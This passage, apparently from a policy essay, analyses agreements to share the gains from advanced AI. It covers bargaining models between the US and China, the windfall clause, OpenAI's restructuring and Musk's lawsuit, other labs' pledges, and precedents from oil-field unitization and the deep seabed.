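The leader may still hold out, because it can gain from delay while the other side loses. Suppose that whenever the two sides agree, each receives its certainty equivalent and they divide the surplus equally. The United States would get 5,789 units today. If it waited, it would get either 5,308 or 6,989, a gamble it would value as much as a guaranteed 6,091. China would get 4,211 units today but would value waiting at only 3,759.

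Forethought replies that China can offer the United States enough to agree now. This works in the example because both sides prefer an immediate deal that gives the United States between 6,091 and 6,241 units, a range of only 150. But an American government that put the chance of good news at 60% instead of 50% would demand about 6,261, which is more than China would offer, so the United States would wait.

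The range is so narrow because a deal next year would still divide the same 10,000 units. If the two sides were sure to reach one, waiting would only add some uncertainty about the terms. The fall in the surplus therefore exaggerates the harm from a short delay that ends in a deal. It matters more as a sign that they may never reach one. If inspections and other safeguards cost 1,000 units, that would be small compared with the surplus at even odds, but larger than the surplus at 99%.

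Forethought also assumes that the governments agree about the odds. When they disagree, waiting can make a deal possible. If two governments were too optimistic about their own chances to agree on any division, and a public test convinced both that the American chance was 80%, they would have a surplus of 8,409 units to share.

Better enforcement could be another reason to wait. Suppose the winner has a 20% chance of honouring an even split agreed today, and new monitoring methods would raise this to 60% for one agreed in two years. If each government is equally likely to win, it values today's promise as much as a guaranteed 219 units and the later one as much as 1,046. Waiting would be worthwhile if the chance that both would still sign was above one in three. They could also sign now and add the monitoring later, but whichever government had pulled ahead by then would have less reason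 to accept it.

### Information that destroys insurance

Economists have long known that information can make people worse off by arriving too early. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) imagines people whose claims to corn depend on something uncertain, such as next year's weather. They can protect themselves by trading these claims, but if someone announces the outcome first, the people with worthless claims have nothing to offer. Risk-averse people would therefore pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

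The two farmers on opposite banks of a river would do the same. If they hear a reliable flood forecast before they agree to share, the one whose bank will stay dry will refuse. Each would give up as much as 6.25 sacks to delay the forecast until after they had signed. Once they have signed, the forecast can't hurt either of them. Hirshleifer likewise finds that the harm disappears when people trade before the information arrives.

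He adds that information can be worth having when people can use it to produce more. For example, a forecast might let the farmers plant everything on the dry bank. *The Two Faces of Information* presents a later, related economic model in which public information helps people protect themselves against a shock but makes it harder for them to insure each other. In a race for a decisive strategic advantage, the damage to insurance probably matters more. A country that learns it is going to lose can strengthen its defences, but they may be useless against a rival that can disarm it.

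People who disagree about the future may be eager to pay for information that costs more than it is worth to society. Hirshleifer gives the example of a horse race that costs $100 to run, although knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. An owner who is sure of winning expects to gain $90, which is not enough to pay for the race alone, but several such owners will happily pay for it together. Similarly, two governments that are each convinced they are ahead in AI may prefer to race and find out who is right rather than buy insurance that neither thinks it needs.

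Secret information causes a different problem. A government that privately knew it was losing would gladly sign an even split, so its rival would have good reason to be suspicious of its eagerness.

### Why more information can make companies readier to sign

Information seems to have the opposite effect on the windfall clause. Bova and colleagues compare an early clause, which firms sign before they know each other's capabilities, with a late clause, which they sign afterwards. They find that firms often have more reason to join the late clause.

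Their measure is the highest donation enmity at which firms would accept a clause strong enough to make the winner completely safe. In the main example, this limit is about 0.42 for an early clause. For a late clause it is

$$\frac{1}{1+s},$$

where $s$ is the leader's safety level without a clause. A leader with a safety level of 0.4 would accept a donation enmity of up to 0.71. The limit is above 0.5 for every leader that isn't already completely safe.

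A late clause is more attractive partly because firms can fit it to the race they are in. An early clause has to take the whole prize to guarantee complete safety however close the race turns out to be. If the firms know that the leader's safety level would otherwise be 0.4, and donation enmity is 0.2, a late pledge of about 65% is enough. The leader's expected payoff then rises from 0.4 to 0.87, and the second firm's from 0.2 to 0.70.

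The two results are compatible because they involve different risks. The leader in this model already knows that it will win, but it still fears a disaster because the second firm's willingness to cut corners forces it to cut corners too. Learning who is ahead doesn't remove that danger, and in a close race it makes the danger worse. The great powers in Forethought's example are insuring themselves against losing, and the news would reveal who will lose.

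Even in the race model, information doesn't always make late clauses better than early ones. When enmity is high, early clauses often have the higher limit. With two firms and enmity of 1, the formulas give an average of about 0.67 for late clauses and 0.71 for early ones. Bova and colleagues play down these exceptions because both limits are already high when a race is that dangerous.

Leaders that are far ahead are a more serious exception. Those that would be completely safe anyway gain nothing by signing, so by Bova and colleagues' own formula they would reject any pledge they disliked at all. But Bova and colleagues' average for late clauses counts these leaders as if they would accept a donation enmity of 0.5. Such leaders win 56% of races in the main example, so the finding that information encourages firms to sign is much more convincing for close races than for races in general.

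The same problem weakens their claim that firms will rarely want to leave an early clause. If both firms have pledged half the prize and have a donation enmity of 0.2, the leader would prefer to leave in about 60% of races, because its safety level without a clause would be above 0.9. This is a reason to make the clause binding before anyone knows who is ahead. But the model doesn't test whether the winner would pay, even under a binding clause, once the race is over and breaking the promise can no longer cause a disaster.

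Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) describes a bargain in which the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it in return. When the rewards for being first are high, this can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large, because a state that is nearly level would rather try to win and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share. In Forethought's example, by contrast, even odds are ideal, because neither side has to give up its place in the race to get a share.

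The effect of better information on safety is also hard to predict. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. It also finds that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether states discover that their capabilities are close or far apart. A published ranking of AI developers could therefore make a race with a clear leader less dangerous while ending that leader's interest in sharing the gains.

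### Which companies could still win

Nobody can observe the odds of winning directly, so the best public evidence is how the leading AI models compare and how often their order changes. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that no model since has led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median leader stayed in first place for about seven weeks.

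These figures count models, so they include cases where a company's new model overtook its own earlier one, as OpenAI's o1 overtook o1-mini in December 2024. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4. That count is only a rough guide because Globaia's scores don't match Epoch's.

Some changes in the lead may also be too small to mean much. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead from o1 on 31 March 2025 and lost it to OpenAI's o3 sixteen days later. The margin of error for Gemini's score overlaps with those of both OpenAI models.

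Even allowing for this, a company that is ahead today has little reason to be certain it will win. Suppose five companies are competing for the 10,000 units. With logarithmic utility, all five would accept an equal split of 2,000 each as long as none had more than about an 83% chance of winning. With square-root utility, the limit falls to about 44%. Seven-week leads make it look very unlikely that any company has an 83% chance of winning, and probably even a 44% chance.

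But companies may not want insurance even when the result is uncertain. Investors who own stock in several of them are already partly insured, and competition law may forbid the deal. The index also can't show which company has the best unreleased model. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a lead of a few weeks at the right moment could matter more than a year's lead did in 2023. The companies may know much more about this than the public does, and each may know things about its own prospects that its rivals don't.

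Developers outside the leading group are not far behind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average difference in score was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at the 14 points a year by which the best score has been rising.

The two figures differ partly because companies release models at irregular intervals. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the gap depends on whether one compares a model that is behind with the next frontier model above or below it. Fitting smooth trends to both groups gives another answer. Whichever figure is better, an agreement among today's three or four strongest companies could still leave out the eventual winner.

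### China, and countries with no real chance

The evidence about the United States and China is less consistent. According to Epoch AI, every model that has led its index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed". Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes the Stanford report that the two countries' models have "traded the lead multiple times since early 2025". By March 2026 the best American model was ahead by only 2.7%.

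The two accounts can't both be true of the same test, so the two organisations must be measuring different things. Epoch's figure is more useful here because it estimates how much later China reaches a given level, and a small difference in score can represent several months. Those months would matter a great deal if whoever first built superintelligence could quickly prevent anyone else from building it, but much less if the technology spread before anyone could use it to dominate.

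The United States also has more money behind it. The Stanford report puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). It is still uncertain who will win, because governments can spend public money and a country seven months behind could catch up by finding a new method or stealing a model.

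It seems reasonable to treat the United States as the favourite, but not as nearly certain to win. Suppose its chance is 80%. If both governments have logarithmic utility, they would still accept an even split. If utility is instead the square root of a government's share, the United States would demand at least 6,432 units, but China could still get as many as 3,568. Even if the American chance were 90%, China could get up to 1,882, or almost a fifth of the total. So a guarantee of a substantial minority share may remain possible for some time after equal shares have become unrealistic.

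Everyone already knows that most countries, and ordinary people everywhere, won't build the most powerful AI. They have no chance of winning to offer in exchange for a share of the gains, so a close race between the leading companies gives them no bargaining power.

Companies' promises to the public can become more expensive before any leader emerges, because their expected cost rises as a windfall becomes more likely. Suppose five equally strong companies share a 5% chance that one of them will eventually earn the windfall in O'Keefe and colleagues' example. If it becomes certain that one of them will, each company's chance rises from 1% to 20%, and its expected cost of signing the windfall clause rises from about $1.08 billion to about $22 billion, or more if the windfall is also closer. The rivals still have as much reason as before to insure each other, since none has pulled ahead.

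## What AI companies did with their early promises

A promise to share future gains gets more expensive to keep as the gains come closer, so the most useful evidence comes from companies that promised early and then became valuable. The main case is OpenAI, which promised in 2019, when it had about 100 employees, that a nonprofit would receive everything its investors and employees earned above a set limit. OpenAI removed the limit in October 2025, when it was worth about $500 billion.

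### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. *An Open Letter*, by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the company's restructuring, quotes an email in which Sam Altman suggested a plan where "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Fortune (2026) found from OpenAI's filings that in 2016 and 2017 the organisation aimed to make AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its mission now is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". That is a lower standard, since everyone could benefit a little while shareholders took nearly all the gains.

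In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The Charter didn't specify how much OpenAI would share or who would receive it. OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

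This commitment goes further than sharing profits, because OpenAI would give up its own chance of winning and ask for nothing in return. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was careful enough and close enough to success. It is also unclear what the clause requires if OpenAI and a rival both have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is quite possible in a close race.

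OpenAI made its promise about money in March 2019. It wanted to raise billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a company that could take investment but limited what each investor could earn. OpenAI (2019) capped returns for the first round at 100 times the original investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI said that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. Later investors were to have different caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Microsoft, which invested that July, was one of these later investors, according to Fortune (2019).

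The cap was also meant to make OpenAI more careful. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a cap, the company might try to capture value without limit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The race model also suggests that a cap would encourage caution.

OpenAI's investors signed agreements that put its Charter ahead of their returns. When investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a financial stake could vote. But the company also wrote in 2019 that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

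### What replaced the cap

OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All own ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

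The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it pays more the further the price has risen. OpenAI describes the extra shares as "significant" but has not published the number.

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total is about $21 for every person alive. These holdings made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

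The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, though it had held the shares for only two months. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced that the Foundation would start with $25 billion for curing diseases and for technical protection against AI risks, but he gave no timetable. Such projects could help people everywhere, but they give nobody a right to a payment. The girl in Azerbaijan might one day get a better medicine, if someone supplies it at a price her family can afford.

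The nonprofit lost some control as well. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AGI technologies were reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that neither is still true. Under the old terms, OpenAI could have decided not to sell AGI if that seemed best for humanity.

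### What the nonprofit would receive under each arrangement

OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the warrant or all of the caps, so outsiders cannot work out exactly what the nonprofit gave up, but they can make a rough comparison.

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company and had a claim to roughly 49% of profits, according to The Decoder. If the nonprofit owned 2% under the old structure, as news reports said in 2023, the other investors and the employees would have had the remaining 49%. If Microsoft's cap was 100 times its investment, it could receive at most $1.3 trillion. If everyone else's caps added up to the same amount, Microsoft, the other investors and the employees could receive a total of $2.6 trillion. Under the same assumption, the combined limit would fall to $520 billion if Microsoft's cap was only 20 times its investment.

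The calculation assumes the company pays out its whole value at once, and it excludes the warrant and any shares issued since the restructuring. The moderate case uses the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in March 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). The extreme case uses $20 trillion, about a sixth of annual world economic output.

| Company value | Old structure, caps of 100 times | Old structure, caps of 20 times | Present 26% stake |
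|---|---|---|---|
| $852 billion | $17 billion | $332 billion | $222 billion |
| $20 trillion | $17.4 trillion | $19.5 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

In the moderate case, which arrangement is better depends on caps that OpenAI has not published. With caps of 100 times, the present stake is worth 13 times as much as the old claim. In the extreme case, the old claim is worth more than three times as much as the present stake under either assumption. The warrant could make up the difference only if it raised the Foundation's stake to at least 87% of the company.

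More generally, if $V$ is the company's value and $L$ is the most that investors and employees could receive, the old arrangement gives the nonprofit more whenever

$$V - L > 0.26V, \quad \text{or} \quad V > 1.35L.$$

The restructuring therefore leaves the public far worse off in the outcome that sharing agreements are mainly about, where one company becomes extraordinarily rich while many people lose their jobs. If OpenAI instead becomes just a very large technology company, the public is probably better off with the shares than with the caps, unless the caps were low.

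A company's market value is also an average over its possible futures. A value of $852 billion could reflect a 4% chance that OpenAI will be worth $20 trillion and a 96% chance that it will be worth about $54 billion. With caps of 100 times investors' money, the nonprofit's old claim would then be worth about $697 billion on average, and its present stake only $222 billion. So the nonprofit could have given up the more valuable asset even though the caps were far from taking effect.

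However, the cap may already have been weakening. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, says that *The Information* and *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, and that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. If the increase applied to every investor and compounded, a limit of $2.6 trillion would reach $16.1 trillion after ten years. At a company value of $20 trillion, the nonprofit would then get $3.9 trillion, less than its present stake would bring. If so, the restructuring cost the public less than it seems to have, but only because OpenAI had already loosened its original promise.

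The Foundation's share of the company can also shrink when OpenAI sells new shares. OpenAI sold $122 billion of shares in its March 2026 funding round. If that diluted every owner equally, a 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%. New investors would have reduced the nonprofit's claim under the old structure as well, because each would have been paid up to their cap before the nonprofit received its share.

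### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, was much worse for the nonprofit, which would have lost control of the company and become a separate charity working on health care, education and science. Its stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain puts at 9% to 19% of the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could object to OpenAI's recapitalization plan because the law makes them responsible for supervising charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reviewed the plan for about a year. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control,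 and the nonprofit ended up with a larger stake.

Most of their conditions concern safety and control. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the Foundation can stop the release of a model. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year the Foundation must have a second director who is not on that board.

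The conditions on sharing are weaker. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs. California Attorney General Bonta also made his approval depend on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit. But his office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets no minimum stake for the Foundation and no deadline for its spending.

The Foundation's board can also give up control of OpenAI by parting with the special class of shares through which the Foundation controls the company. The board must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change in the company's mission. To block either one, the attorney general would then have to persuade a court to intervene.

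Elected state officials are also imperfect representatives of humanity. OpenAI's first commitment in the California agreement is to keep its headquarters in the state, and the introduction mentions local jobs and tax revenue. These benefit Californians but not people elsewhere.

Some critics doubt that the Foundation's control means much. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who calls it "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The board did try once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but investors considered suing, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. That episode is stronger evidence for Weissman's view than the Foundation's formal powers are against it.

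The overlap between the boards is a related problem. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so largely the same people were responsible for collecting the public's share and for the business that owed it. The old board approved the new terms unanimously, so legally the recipient agreed to exchange the cap for shares. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a distributor outside the company's control, which would make this kind of renegotiation much harder.

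### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit purpose. He asked the court to remove Altman and reverse the restructuring. He also sought up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come with no conditions, and that he had himself proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled it.

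In May 2026 a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains that he had three years to claim breach of a charitable trust and two to claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI said that someone so close to its early work should have known much sooner.

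The jury found that the claims were late and, as the verdict form required, skipped the remaining questions, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge adopted the jury's findings. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, therefore warns against reading the result as judicial approval of what OpenAI did. By October, Musk had asked for a separate judgment that would let him appeal at once, but the court had not granted it. The two sides were still litigating competition-law claims, and a court-appointed mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute, which would leave undecided whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

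Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for promises about the distant future. OpenAI moved away from its original form in several steps over several years. Someone who sued after the first step might have struggled to show harm, because the profit cap was still in place and the nonprofit was still in charge. Time limits are less of a problem for a windfall clause once payments are due, because a recipient can usually bring a new claim for each payment the company misses.

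The case also shows that few people can enforce a promise made to everyone. Musk could sue OpenAI because he had donated to it, but he also owned a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Members of the public generally have to rely on an attorney general. So far, attorneys general have won more for the public through negotiation than Musk has with his lawsuit.

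### The Charter since the restructuring

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, which was still on its website in June 2026. The attorneys general made the company adopt it as the principles for carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in Delaware's office called this one of the key concessions they won. So OpenAI has in effect repeated its promise to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it. But Not For Private Gain says that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. OpenAI also has not explained how it would carry out the promise.

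*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, lists five new principles and leaves out this promise. The closest statement is a prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a rival finish first. Under another principle, "adaptability", OpenAI expects to change its positions as it learns more and promises to be open about doing so.

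Altman's principle of "universal prosperity" also differs from the 2019 promise. He wants to make AI cheap and put it in everyone's hands, and suggests that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the value it creates. *OpenAI redefines its mission*, from heise online, also notes a shift since 2018 from long-term risks towards economic questions. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" and said that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity.

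Cheap access to AI could be worth more to many people than a small dividend. But a company that sells access is still doing ordinary business and can raise the price later. In 2019 OpenAI said where the money would go if it made too much. In these newer documents it mostly leaves that decision to governments, as in its proposal for a public wealth fund.

### Why OpenAI changed the terms

OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was money. Its lawyers told the court that it needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, and the company says that ordinary shares help it raise capital and recruit. O'Keefe and colleagues feared that the windfall clause would also put investors off. Five months after the restructuring, OpenAI closed its $122 billion round. Microsoft alone had put in $13 billion while OpenAI still capped investors' returns, but the cap might have made a round this large much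 harder to raise.

Taylor gives a reason that has more to do with the public. The nonprofit now has "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives", whereas under the cap it might have received almost nothing for decades. If money spent on safety or medicine is worth much more before AGI than after it, $130 billion in shares now could do more good than a larger claim later. This only works if the nonprofit sells some of its shares and spends the proceeds fairly soon.

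Critics think OpenAI is abandoning the mission it was founded to protect. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that experts worried OpenAI was misusing the tax exemptions that charities receive. Not For Private Gain considers the final restructuring a substantial improvement on the first proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission. It also fears that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed, because the Foundation gets the extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold. That matters for safety because a committee of the Foundation decides whether a model is too dangerous to release.

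Altman seems to accept part of the concern about investors. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI will not sell shares to the public until it can make confident claims about the safety of its models, because a listing could push it to put investors' expectations first. But private investors also want returns, and without a cap on those returns they gain from every further increase in the company's value.

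OpenAI had not won anything when it changed the terms. It was in an expensive race and wanted more money to stay in it. The episode is therefore better evidence that a promise can weaken during the race, at least when the company that made it can help rewrite it, than that winners don't pay. It is weaker evidence about contracts with an independent recipient, because OpenAI never signed one.

The early promise also shows that a promise can lose much of its value and still leave the public with more than if nobody had made it. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, no attorney general could have demanded anything for humanity, and a charity would probably not own about a quarter of it.

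### What other companies have promised

Anthropic, whose founders mostly came from OpenAI, has focused on who controls the company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in 2023, is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. The trustees could appoint directors who favour sharing the gains from AI, but the trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

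Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all of the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If they together owned 10% of Anthropic, a figure chosen only for illustration, the pledge would cover 8% of the company's value. That is less than a third of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, though the founders would be giving away their own money.

Personal pledges have some advantages over a company's promise. They don't put off investors, because shareholders lose nothing, and they still apply if another company buys Anthropic. But a founder can postpone giving or change their mind, and the public probably couldn't sue to enforce the pledge. The founders also choose the causes, and may not choose ones that help the people who lose most from AI. It could soon become clearer whether they will keep their pledges, because Anthropic has filed to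 sell shares to the public, which would make it much easier for them to turn their holdings into donations.

The other leading developers have promised less. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure within Google, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had failed. Their plan concerned control of the technology and would not have given the public a share of the profits. Meta has shared access to its AI by releasing many of its Llama models for anyone to download, but it can choose not to release future models. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did pledge in 2015 to give away 99% of their Facebook shares during their lives, long before anyone valued the company mainly for its AI.

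Musk set up xAI as a public benefit corporation in 2023, and CNBC later reported that it had dropped this status by May 2024. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for moving away from its own public commitments. None of these three companies appears to have promised the public a fixed share of its AI profits, and no leading developer is known to have agreed to share profits with its rivals.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026. Its reported terms include audits, internal controls and a committee of each company's board, but nothing about sharing the gains. The accord shows that all the main American developers can agree to the same document within weeks when the president asks them to. But no court can enforce it, and the companies might have been much slower to sign if it had cost them part of their profits.

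## Earlier deals made before anyone knew who would gain

OpenAI weakened its promise before anyone had won the AI race, so its history isn't evidence of how a sharing agreement fares once the winners are known. Some older agreements are more useful. The closest match comes from American oil fields, where companies made hundreds of sharing agreements, some before drilling and some after.

### Oil companies above a shared reservoir

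An oil reservoir often lies beneath land with many owners, who lease the drilling rights to different companies. Under American law the oil belongs to whoever pumps it out, so each company has a reason to drill quickly and drain its neighbours' oil. A one-acre plot in Kilgore, Texas, once had 27 producing wells. Fast pumping also wastes oil because it releases the underground pressure that pushes oil to the surface, leaving much of the remaining oil trapped in the rock.

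Companies can stop the race by unitizing the field, which means one of them runs the whole reservoir and they all share the costs and revenues. In the 1940s a trade journal estimated that doing this early would recover two to five times as much oil from one common type of field. Unitizing resembles an AI sharing agreement in that it protects each company against having the poorest lease and gives them all less reason to rush.

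*The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985) compares how often companies managed to unitize oil fields in three states between 1948 and 1975. Most of Wyoming's oil land is federal, and the federal government encouraged companies to unitize before they found any oil. Oklahoma and Texas allowed unitizing only once a field was fully developed.

| | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
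|---|---|---|---|
| When companies usually agreed | Before finding oil | After developing the field | After developing the field |
| Agreement needed | A majority | 63% by acreage (85% before 1951) | Everyone |
| Share of oil from fully unitized fields, 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| Share of oil from fully unitized fields, 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

Before drilling, nobody knows which leases are best, so companies can divide shares by acreage. After drilling, each company has its own wells and records, and its engineers have their own view of the rock. On the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60% to 100%, which helped to delay an agreement for nine years. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, trace most failed negotiations to this kind of private information. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, a laboratory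 experiment modelled on oil negotiations, also finds that imperfect information undermines agreement.

In Forethought's example of the United States and China, news about who will win destroys the surplus from a deal. Oil-field deals fail for a different reason. The surplus can stay large after drilling, because the companies are still wasting oil by competing, but they can't agree on how to divide it. They usually come to terms late in a field's life, when production has settled most of the arguments about whose lease was better and much of the waste has already happened.

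Some companies also gain by holding out. Suppose that a year's delay destroys 5% of a field worth $100 million, but a company that refuses to sign can raise its share by two percentage points. A company that began with 5% of the field would end up with 7% of $95 million, or $6.65 million instead of $5 million. One that began with 40% would get $39.9 million instead of $40 million, so it would rather sign now. This fits Libecap and Wiggins's finding that small companies with productive leases were the main opponents of unitizing.

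Texan companies could often unitize without a small holdout, but this was expensive. The Slaughter field ended up divided into 28 separate areas, and the companies spent more than $150 million drilling 427 extra wells along the boundaries to stop oil from crossing them. An AI agreement can't leave out a holdout as easily if that holdout is the leading company.

### How much the oil evidence shows about timing

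Libecap and Wiggins tried to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of field size and depletion. They estimate that federal policy put Wyoming's unitized share in 1975 about 59 percentage points above what Texas's rules would have produced, and that Oklahoma's rules added 14 points. But with only three states, they can't separate the effect of the rules from the effects of other lasting differences between the states. For example, *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* argues that land ownership patterns help explain why Oklahoma's and Texas's laws differ so much. The federal government also rewarded companies for unitizing by extending their leases and exempting them from a limit on how much land they could hold.

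Older federal fields are a better test of timing. They had the same exemption from the land limit, but companies had drilled there before negotiating, and the talks dragged on and often collapsed, as in Texas. Companies discovered Salt Creek, Wyoming's largest field, in 1917 but didn't unitize it until 1939, although the federal government only began a policy of encouraging unitization in 1930. The comparison holds the landowner constant, but it is only suggestive because Libecap and Wiggins give no failure rate for the older fields.

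The figures for Texas understate how much its producers cooperated, because they leave out agreements that covered only part of a field. In 1971 fully unitized fields produced 14% of the state's oil, and the 15 largest partial agreements covered another 26%. The total of 40% was slightly more than Oklahoma's 35% from fully unitized fields, though still far below Wyoming's 72%. Weaver (1986) is a book partly about how Texas achieved so much without the compulsory law that every other producing state had by 1985. Partial agreements were only moderately less efficient than full ones. By one estimate, they recovered 39% of the oil in a field, compared with 44% under a full agreement. The evidence from Texas therefore supports agreeing early more than it supports compulsion.

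Compulsion still mattered in Oklahoma, where 134 of a random sample of 261 unitized fields lacked unanimous approval. Under the Texan rule, which required unanimity, a single refusal could have blocked any of those 134. An AI agreement that takes effect only when every competitor has signed could be blocked in the same way.

The Wyoming agreements also shared less than the acreage rule suggests. Once drilling began, only leases in areas proven to contain commercial oil received a share of the revenue. The agreements therefore insured companies against having a poorer part of the reservoir, but not against having land outside it. A similar AI deal would divide the gains among the companies that succeeded and leave out those that failed, which need the insurance most.

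The history of Texas suggests that governments may not fix the problem later. The small companies that refused private deals there also lobbied against compulsory unitization and defeated repeated attempts to introduce it over 26 years. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) covers the five largest fields found in Oklahoma and Texas between 1926 and 1935. Companies in those fields generally failed to unitize, and the states instead limited how much each could pump. These limits favoured small companies, which then had even more to lose from sharing. An AI company that had pulled ahead could likewise spend money on lobbying to keep a legislature from dividing its gains.

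AI differs from oil in several ways that make agreement harder. Oil companies could divide the gains by acreage, which seemed fair to everyone and which anyone could measure. Nothing similar exists for AI, and counting chips or money spent would favour whoever was already ahead. Large oil companies also dealt with each other again on other fields, so a reputation for cheating could hurt them. Above all, no amount of oil from one field would have let a company ignore the courts.

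### The deep seabed

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the ocean floor, much of it beyond any country's jurisdiction. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating this seabed as the common heritage of mankind. Nobody knew when mining would become profitable or which companies would do it. But only a few rich countries had the technology, so most governments already knew they would receive money rather than pay it.

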